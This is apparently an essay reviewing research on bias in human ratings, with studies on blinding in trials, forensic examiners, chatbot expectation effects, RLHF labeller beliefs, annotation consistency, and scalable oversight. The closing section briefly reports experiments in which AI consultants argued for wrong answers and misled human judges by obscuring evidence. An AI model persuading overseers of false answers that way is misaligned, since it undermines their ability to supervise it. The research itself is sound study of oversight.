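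The largest gap came from a trial of two wrinkle fillers. The doctors who had given the injections examined the patients in person and found a standardised benefit of 1.57 for the new filler. Three blinded investigators working from photographs found 0.47. Some of that gap may be due to the photographs, since wrinkles may look different in person. Many of the trials had similar problems, and none in the 2012 review was free of all five confounders that the researchers had listed in advance.

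### Why another pooled figure shows no effect

A review of reviews seems to contradict these results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports both the 0.64 and the −0.23, but it also combines four studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death. Across those four studies, the ratio of odds ratios for unblinded assessors was 1.01, or practically no bias.

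One explanation is that some outcomes, such as death, leave assessors little room for judgement even when they know the treatment. If many of the outcomes are like this, they will dilute any bias in the rest. But the studies behind the 1.01 figure also used a weaker method. They compared blinded trials with different, unblinded trials, and the blinded trials may also have been larger and better run. So we can't conclude from these two figures alone that subjectivity explains the difference between 0.64 and 1.01.

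Another result in the same review is more useful because it comes from a single study using one method. In trials without double blinding, where patients as well as staff or assessors might know the treatment, the ratio was 0.77 for subjective outcomes, 0.91 for objective outcomes other than death, and 1.07 for death. We would expect this order if bias arises only where outcomes leave room for judgement. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and some of the bias may have come from the patients.

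Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, drew on 47 studies and were more cautious. They concluded that trials without blinding may overestimate benefits, but that the effect is modest and the evidence mostly of low certainty, which means that the true effect could be substantially different. Their figures for assessors who gave yes-or-no verdicts, set beside the earlier ones, are:

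| Source | What it compared | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Assessors of the same patients, mostly subjective outcomes | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Page and colleagues | Different trials, all outcomes | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, adjusted for other flaws (one study) | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
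| Pitre and colleagues | Blinded and unblinded assessment within trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Pitre and colleagues rated the last figure, an exaggeration of about 14%, as moderately certain, higher than the others. It is also the most relevant to AI raters, because it isolates the effect of what the assessor knows from everything else about a trial. It rests on 83 trials, so it is a safer guess at the average than 36%. Restricting the comparisons between different trials to subjective outcomes gave similar results, which is weak evidence against the idea that subjectivity explains the whole effect. Pitre and colleagues also mention MetaBLIND, a large study that found no evidence that blinding changes results, though its estimates were imprecise enough to allow for bias in either direction.

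### After hearing of a confession

Forensic examiners learn about suspects much as raters learn about models. In the experiment mentioned earlier, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their past judgements after hearing of a confession or alibi. The experiment had only six participants, so one or two more changed verdicts would have moved the figure noticeably.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* measured consistency under conditions designed to minimise bias. It notes that earlier research had found changed decisions both with and without biasing information, so ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for part of the 17%. In a companion experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave five examiners misleading context under real working conditions, and four of them changed their earlier identifications. A sample of five is too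 small to estimate reliably how often this happens.

Many more experiments than these two now support an effect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced examiners. The count shows that the problem is common but doesn't measure its size.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study of fingerprint examiners that is closer to AI rating. Fingerprint software searches a database and lists possible matches, with the most similar first. The researchers shuffled this list before examiners saw it. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

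The face-recognition paper's own experiment shows that a label can affect one kind of answer without affecting another. 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. Each candidate came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, supposedly from a computer but actually assigned at random. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, candidates marked 98 averaged 4.21 and those marked 84 averaged 3.20. But when participants had to name the culprit, they chose candidates with each score about equally often.

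In a second task, the candidates came with invented biographies instead of scores, and the result was nearly the reverse. The biographies had only a marginal effect on similarity ratings overall, but participants most often accused the man with a record of similar crimes. They may have treated the record as ordinary evidence, since it is a reason to suspect someone even if he doesn't look much like the robber. The score mainly changed how alike the faces seemed, perhaps because it was supposed to measure resemblance.

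### Overselling and underselling a chatbot

Experiments on AI have used descriptions of the model in the same way. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six chatbots, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first saw a web page introducing the model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a better model than the one they would use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a worse model.

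Participants rated the model before and after using it. One questionnaire covered how useful and easy to use it was, and another how intelligent it seemed. The average ratings before use were:

| What the page described | Usefulness and ease (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A worse model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

For intelligence, the gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.66 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the oversold group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the undersold group about 68% of the time. Most of the gap came from underselling, since people who had read about a better model didn't rate it significantly higher than people who had read the truth. (One sentence in the paper puts the first questionnaire before the web page. If that was the real order, the page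 can't have caused these differences, but the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to it.)

Participants then used the chatbot to try to recreate a picture, to write a message applying for a sales job, and to invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own. The bigger the false claim, the more people corrected for it. Morabito and colleagues stress that the gap narrowed but did not close, and conclude that users' ratings still reflect how the chatbot was described to them.

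The narrowing of the gap during use seems at least as important as the gap that remained. The paper lists statistical tests for the gap before use and the change during use, but not for the gap at the end, on which its title depends. Any remaining gap could also have another cause. Everyone had stated an expectation by answering much the same questions about an hour earlier, and people may have stayed close to their own first answers, as participants did in the laboratory experiments on commitment, rather than to the web page. A group that read the page but skipped the first questionnaire would help separate these two explanations.

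Morabito and colleagues also found that participants' ratings changed with how well the model had met their expectations and how much more confident they had become about working with it. An increase of one standard deviation in either went with a rise of 0.36 to 0.50 standard deviations in the ratings. The quality of the finished work didn't predict the change.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with those of human graders at only about 0.30. The human graders agreed with one another no better, which is understandable when judging how funny a phrase is. Grades this noisy can hide a real relationship, although they did distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Reporting that a model exceeded expectations is also not very different from reporting an improved opinion of it. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the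 two questions at different times and on different scales.

The false descriptions did not significantly affect the quality of the work, but they changed how people did it. In the task with the initials, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, mostly demands for another attempt, while the undersold group wrote longer messages and built on the chatbot's suggestions. The phrases that oversold participants submitted were also about twice as close to the chatbot's own wording. So when raters write their own prompts, their expectations can change the conversations they judge, and two raters who disagree about a model may each be right about the conversation they saw.

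The effect was strongest in this task, perhaps because it was the most open-ended. But the task also always came last, so the expectations may have had longer to build up.

In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260, using a short statement before a suggestion to raise or lower people's expectations. Higher expectations led to more favourable scores for equally good suggestions, and the distortion grew with the mismatch between expectation and actual performance. Language models acting as judges showed the same bias, so replacing human raters with AI doesn't remove the need to hide labels. Sun and colleagues also report that people tended to adjust their scores without being aware of it, so raters probably couldn't correct for a label by trying to ignore it.

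### When a belief about the system belongs in the rating

Some ratings are partly predictions, so the rater needs an opinion about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A person labelling the two routes for training should prefer the cliff road if the car will drive perfectly, and the inland road if it won't.

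Standard models of preference data leave this out. One assumes that labellers judge only what happened in the clip, and another that they judge each action as if the system would behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose that labellers imagine the system continuing as well or as badly as they believe it can. The probability of preferring the first clip is then

P = e^(αV₁) / (e^(αV₁) + e^(αV₂))

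V₁ and V₂ are the values of the actions in each clip, given how the labeller expects the system to behave. The number α describes how reliably she picks the better clip.

Suppose two labellers watch the same clips and agree that the cliff road is worth +10 if the car stays on it and −90 if it falls, and that the inland road is worth 0. Let α be 0.2. If one labeller puts the risk of falling at 5%, she values the cliff road at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5 and prefers it 73% of the time. If the other puts the risk at 20%, he values it at −10 and prefers it only 12% of the time.

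Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should hold whichever belief leads to the best system after training, which is usually an accurate view of what the system will be able to do. They tested this with simulated labellers and an agent crossing a grid with a cliff. When the agent took a random step half the time, labellers who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labellers who assumed perfect control. But when the agent took random steps only 10% of the time, the labellers who assumed perfect control did better than the accurate ones.

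In an experiment with people, one group watched a video of the car driving well before labelling, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster and a more cautious version, both of them legal driving.

The group that had seen the crash chose the cautious version more often than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group was more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear whether the crash video made people more cautious, the good-driving video made them less cautious, or both.

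The analysis also left out a lot of data. Of 259 people recruited, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers used 46 from each group. They counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. Since a video of a crash could change how confident people feel, this filter may have kept different kinds of answers in different groups. Seeing a crash may also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues found that people who saw the crash wrote less favourably about the car's skills, which supports their interpretation but doesn't rule out a general increase in caution.

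If they are right, blinding can make this kind of rating less accurate, because a labeller who knows nothing about the car has to guess how well it drives and may guess badly. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the system's current behaviour, and warn that choosing a flattering sample would be manipulation. This advice fits Thompson's test of relevance for forensic evidence. How often the car crashes is relevant to which road it should take, but the manufacturer's name adds little once the labeller knows the crash rate.

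### Do public leaderboards measure expectations?

Morabito and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their experiment. They write that the preference data behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena (now Arena) measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the models.

The experiment doesn't show that expectations bias Arena's ranking. Each participant used one model, believed they knew its name, and gave it an overall rating, whereas Arena's ranking counts only blinded votes between two answers. Morabito and colleagues say that evaluations based on users' judgement must either hide the models' identities or measure what users expected, and Arena already hides them.

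Comparing two answers also cancels the effect of some expectations that blinding leaves in place. A rater who is impressed by AI in general may think too highly of both answers, but that gives neither an advantage, just as leniency towards every patient doesn't favour the new treatment.

Reputations could still affect votes when names are hidden. Morabito and colleagues point out that hiding names works only if users can't recognise a model from its writing, and they leave open how much blinding achieves in practice. Models have characteristic phrasing and layout, and Arena reveals the names after each vote, so regular visitors get some practice at telling them apart. This would distort the ranking only if visitors recognised a model often enough and then let its name sway them.

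Suppose two models are equally good, and visitors recognise one of them in a fifth of their votes. If recognition raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it wins 52% of all votes, a lead of about 14 points on the chess-style scale that such leaderboards use. That wouldn't lift a poor model to the top, but it could decide the order of two that are nearly tied. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A site could do so by asking a random sample of visitors to guess the models before the names appear, then checking whether votes follow the guesses, including the wrong ones. Wrong guesses are especially informative because they separate the effect of a model's reputation from the effect of its answers' quality.

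So the charge is plausible for ratings people give when they know which product they are rating, as in satisfaction surveys or with the thumbs-up button in an app. It would also apply to a ranking built from votes between named models, such as the votes of the students who compared answers about circuits. It is so far only a suspicion for leaderboards that hide the models' names.

### Which ratings are most exposed?

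Expectations probably matter most when the item is ambiguous. The face-recognition paper describes forensic studies in which case information influenced judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, and of distorted bite marks more than clear ones. The clinical trials offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

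If the same holds for AI, Nadia's verdict on whether a program passes its tests should be fairly safe from bias even if she knows who made it. Her opinion of the code's elegance is more at risk, and so is a score for how helpful or harmful a reply is, because people can reasonably disagree about where on the scale it belongs. Close comparisons should also be more open to bias than easy ones, and a developer trying to tell two versions of a model apart will have many of them.

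Ratings of a whole system seem more vulnerable to expectations than ratings of a single answer. To judge how intelligent a chatbot is, a person has to combine her memory of many exchanges with whatever she had heard about it. In Morabito's experiment, the description shifted ratings of intelligence more than ratings of usefulness. The experiment has no comparable figure for single answers, because participants didn't grade their own work, but Sun's experiments suggest that expectations can also affect how people judge individual suggestions.

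It is less clear whether expectations shift scores more than choices. A random confidence score changed how similar two faces seemed to people but not whom they accused, while a criminal record had more effect on the accusations. In the medical trials, expectations shifted both yes-or-no verdicts and scores. Asking raters to choose between two named models therefore may not protect the data from their expectations.

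Researchers who test psychological treatments already take precautions with ratings of this kind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 studies, of which 18 relied mainly on an assessor's or clinician's rating. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, although five didn't explain how they kept them blinded.

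## How consistent are preference annotators with their own earlier judgements?

One way to look for commitment is to have raters judge the same thing twice, since a rater committed to a view should stick to it. Researchers also need to know, as with the fingerprint examiners, how often raters change their minds when they have learned nothing new.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. People were less consistent when they had first called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

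The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were more consistent. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. The two results may not conflict, because a one-point move can turn "A slightly better" into "about the same", which the first study would count as a change. The second study also asked about the responses' meaning and form, a narrower question than which answer someone would like to receive.

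### Defending a choice they never made

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when the record of their choice is wrong. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice. In the original 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for another. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

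Wu recruited 50 people through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public preference dataset. After half of their choices, they saw a page with only one of the two responses, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and had to write why. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had just rejected. The pages had no "A" or "B" label that might have revealed the swap.

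People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 people. The 95% confidence interval, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the four swaps on each person were swaps on four different people.

One participant chose an answer explaining that people called Lucifer the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

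Language models sorted all 200 justifications by the response they drew on, and Wu reports a manual check of the results:

| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that fits either | 71 | 35.5% |

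When people missed the swap but wrote something specific, they argued from their original choice in 69 justifications and from the substitute in 42 (third row). Only those 42 clearly defend a verdict the person never gave. In the other 69, people may have partly remembered their original choice, or written from memory without rereading the page. Vague praise such as "Good response. I like it" is not evidence either way.

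So some people will defend a judgement because they believe it is theirs. This resembles Luu and Stocker's finding that people treat their own uncertain judgements as settled, except that here the judgement was not actually theirs. But the experiment also suggests that people were weakly committed to their real choice, since they accepted its opposite moments later. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, as participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

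The experiment also lacks a useful comparison, in which people are shown one of the two responses and asked what is good about it. They would presumably have found something to praise without believing that they had chosen it. Some of the 42 may have done the same, especially since the page required a written reason of a minimum length.

A change in later choices would be a better sign of commitment. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people whose choice of face had been swapped carried the false preference into later choices, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Nobody asked the 50 annotators to judge their pairs again. A second round would be very informative because the experimenter picks the swapped pairs at random, which in effect randomly assigns the prior commitment. If annotators then shifted towards responses they had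 once rejected, the cause would have to be the false record or the reasons they wrote to support it.

Some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine described the manipulation although they had never objected during the task. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training data, because annotation platforms record only the choice, so someone who notices a swap but says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as someone who doesn't notice.

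In ordinary annotation, no swap corrupts the label. The platform stores the response the rater clicks on, whether or not she could recognise her choice a moment later, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. Professional platforms also often keep both responses on the screen, as Wu acknowledges, and they don't usually ask for reasons. Fifty crowdworkers reading short answers may not be typical of trained annotators.

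The result matters more for quality checks. If a team leader sends Nadia one of her old ratings and asks whether she stands by it, her "yes" is poor evidence that the record is correct, even with a fluent explanation. Records can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the rater's judgement. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that took months to find by inspecting the data. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

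### Ratings that contradict each other

Many annotators may have no settled preference for their answers to reflect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and give different answers a few months later. They looked for this pattern in two datasets with 100-point scales. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are.

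Two similar items rated by the same person counted as an inconsistent pair if their scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

Both figures include cases where a good rater should give different ratings. The PRISM pairs had similar prompts, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those also had replies from the same model. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, one prompt was worse than the other, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

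The inconsistencies in PRISM's 44 exact repeats are harder to excuse. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no preference, 14 to people constructing a preference on the spot from whatever struck them, four to careless reading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

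The researchers assigned these labels based on their own judgement of the content. They classified the greetings as showing no preference because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about a greeting. So their finding that all the contradictions about generic content came from people without preferences is nearly true by definition.

In the three PluriHarms pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, about 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The averages for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's ratings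 as a whole, and more raters wouldn't have removed the effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators, and each panel decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, since their total of 28 is about that share of the prompts if the dataset has 150. In that case, filtering out the less consistent annotators would reverse the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

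The more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts as well as adding noise.

Their measure of consistency makes this hard to judge because it doesn't use repeated items. It divides the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that person's scores. Suppose five privacy prompts range from mild to serious, and Nadia scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while a colleague gives all five a 90. Her variance is 800 and his is zero, so he counts as more consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. Dividing by each person's usual spread corrects for people who use more of the scale in general, but Nadia's distinctions between mild and serious prompts still count as inconsistency. Her colleague is also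 the stricter rater, with an average of 90 to her 50. Strict raters could therefore look consistent partly because their scores bunch together at the top.

Even real inconsistency wouldn't show that prior commitments influenced the annotators, because neither analysis measured what they expected to find. People can contradict themselves because they are bored, misread a prompt, or don't care how a chatbot greets them. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains everything, since people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, but several explanations that don't involve expectations remain.

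Prior commitment may make ratings more consistent. If a rater has decided that model A is better and recognises its style, she will pick it today and again next month, and so score well on a consistency check. To attribute a contradiction between two ratings to commitment, a researcher would have to show that the rater's expectation changed between them and that her scores changed with it.

### What a long session does to ratings

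Raters usually judge many items in a row, and the early ones can affect the rest. Commitment is one possible reason, but there are at least three others, and they should leave different traces in the data:

| Explanation | What the rater does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Reads less carefully as time passes | More errors late in the session, whatever she concluded earlier |
| Contrast | Judges an item against the one before it | Lower scores for items that follow a very good one |
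| Learning the scale | Avoids extreme scores until she has seen the range | Early scores that bunch in the middle |
| Commitment | Leans towards a verdict she has already reached | Later scores that depend on her verdict, even when the items and their order are the same |

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) studied how people learn a scale. It used circles instead of AI responses because nobody disputes which of two circles is larger. The 240 participants saw five circles one at a time and placed each on a ten-step scale, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest. Two participants saw each of the 120 possible orders, and nobody could change an earlier score.

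People gave the two smallest circles lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest somewhat higher ones. They seem to have avoided extreme scores at first in case a more extreme circle was coming.

This is a sensible way to behave. If Nadia knows nothing about the items still to come, her best estimate of where an item stands, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

score = r / (t + 1)

Suppose Nadia gives each response a score of r/(t + 1), where t is the number of responses she has seen so far, including this one, and r is its rank among them, counting up from the worst. She sees the worst of five responses first, then the three best, and finally the second worst. The worst response gets 1/2, as the first one always does. The last response ranks second of five, so it gets 2/6, or 1/3. Nadia has scored the worst response above a better one, although she remembers everything and has no bias.

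Wang and Pananjady prove that if someone scores four or more items using only each item's position and its rank among those seen so far, at least one order will produce such a contradiction. They also showed 50 people circles in the order from the example. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored the two the wrong way round.

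The first score meets the definition of a prior commitment, because people recorded it before they had seen everything and couldn't change it afterwards. It was out of date once they had seen the later circles, but it needn't have made them judge those circles unfairly.

In another experiment with ten circles, 25 people saw the five smallest first and then the five largest. Another 25 saw the five largest twice, in different orders. Both groups finished with the same five circles, but the first group scored them 8.99 out of 10 on average and the second group 6.78. The instructions called for a difference, because people had to place each circle within the whole set they would see. The correct averages were 8 for the first group and 5.5 for the second. A similar shift would be a mistake if raters were supposed to use a fixed standard, such as whether a response contains a factual error. The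 experiment also can't show whether the scores differed because people had learned the range of sizes or because they compared each circle with the one just before it.

The best evidence for labels on real text comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), a study that randomly assigned 917 annotators to one of five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators judged whether a tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech, and a tweet could contain both.

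| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

When the second question immediately followed the first, the order of the questions changed the share of hate speech by only 1.4 percentage points and the share of offensive language by 0.3. The order should have mattered most in those layouts if the first answer committed people to a view of the tweet. It mattered more when annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets before going back through them with the other. They then found less of whatever they looked for in the second round, and the share of offensive language fell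 from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were tired by then.

This points to fatigue more than to commitment, though not conclusively. Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The later experiment found a much smaller difference in the same direction.

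*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer project, in which three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement among them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention. Fatigue seems a natural explanation for both changes.

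The timing of the labels predicted agreement better than anything else. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated their labels. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may well have been sitting together, and might have talked. If so, part of the same-minute agreement wasn't independent, and part of the decline came from the students no longer working side by side. The study measured whether the students agreed with one another, so it isn't direct evidence of whether any of them would have repeated their own labels.

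### First impressions of a response

Raters may also form a view of a response that influences their more specific judgements about it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found signs of this with the language models of the time. They asked crowdworkers to check responses for ten kinds of error, and sometimes included a response to a completely different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other responses, although pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make it false or self-contradictory.

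Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided the response was bad and then expected it to contain errors. That would be a prior commitment formed within seconds. But annotators may also have misunderstood the criteria, since an accurate summary of the wrong article is, in the everyday sense, a wrong answer.

The same paper reports a priming effect. One group checked for the ten errors before giving an overall score, while another gave only an overall score. For almost every kind of error, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors that people had marked. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors changes what people think of the whole response.

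This is plausible, but the comparison would probably have come out the same way without any priming, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores in the first group. If a rater wrongly believes a response contains a false claim, she will mark the error and also lower her score, whereas another rater's score won't reflect her mistake. A fairer test would take the error marks from a third group and compare them with both sets of scores.

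If the effect is real, a developer may welcome it, since a list of errors commits raters to criteria rather than to a verdict. Hosking and colleagues also found that people gave little weight to factual errors in their overall scores when they used their own criteria, so a reminder to check the facts might improve the scores. The harm would come if the list left out something important.

### Three bad suggestions, then seven more

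The most direct test of whether early experience with an AI system biases later judgements found no effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and decided whether that figure was correct. The first three suggestions were all correct for a random half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

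Starting with three errors did not make people meaningfully more suspicious, and starting with three correct figures did not make them meaningfully more relaxed, though both effects would be expected. The two groups were about equally accurate on the last seven tables and missed about as many errors.

Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have judged each table afresh, or they may have arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change. A third possibility is that some people never noticed the early errors, so those errors couldn't lower their opinion of the AI. People caught about 80% of simple mistakes, such as a misspelt number or a figure from the wrong year, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The task was also short, and people weren't asked to state the impression of the AI they had formed from the first tables.

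A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, and also with a general belief that AI is reliable acting as a prior commitment.

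But nobody assigned these attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful in general. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they may have weighed the evidence no better than enthusiasts and only needed less of it to call a figure wrong.

In that case, their advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 15%. When four out of seven suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right 72% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. When only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right about 75% of the time and the enthusiast about 83%. A company that hired sceptics to check a fairly reliable system would catch more of its errors but also face many more false alarms.

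## Can people correct a wrong first belief when they judge a stronger AI?

The people who checked emissions figures in Beck's experiment had the relevant table in front of them. A rater judging a model's answer about surgery or contract law may have nothing to check it against and may know too little to spot a mistake. If her first belief is also wrong, her only help may come from an AI, perhaps the model she is judging. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

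Debate and consultancy are two ways of using AI to inform such a rater. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and she decides which is right. In a consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, and she can often question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is much like a judge in a consultancy. It also summarises earlier experiments in which consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with them than with debates. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

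Debate could help a judge who starts out wrong, because one of the debaters will always argue against her first belief. A consultant argues against it only if it is on the other side.

### Loyalty and deference

Suppose Nadia thinks the answer to a legal question is A, and the model argues for B. She might stay with A because she has already said so, or defer to the model and switch to B because it probably knows better. These tendencies are opposite, but either can lead her to the wrong answer.

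When the model argues for the answer a rater first chose, loyalty to that answer and deference to the model both lead her to keep it, so her final answer doesn't show which one influenced her. Only cases where the model contradicts her first answer can separate the two. The difference matters because an organisation that stops asking for early verdicts might reduce loyalty but would do nothing about deference.

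### An adviser that is usually right

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew only that the model usually answered correctly.

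They gave a probability for each option, questioned the model without using the internet, and then gave their probabilities again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two short arguments by the model, one for each option.

People's first answers were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

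The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Shifts are measured in the log-odds of p, the probability a person gives to the model's answer. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, as Bayes' rule does. People who hadn't read the two arguments moved by 1.60 on average, and people who had read them moved by 1.07. A shift of 1.60 would take someone from 50% to 83%, and a shift of 1.07 would take them from 50% to 74%.

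Someone who had no idea of the answer but knew that the model was right three times out of four should end up 75% confident in the model's answer. So the people who had read both arguments moved by about the right amount on average, while the others moved too far. But the first group's final probabilities were less accurate overall, on a score that penalises confident mistakes. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater confidence in a model that was usually right. It is therefore unclear whether the arguments improved people's beliefs or only made them less confident.

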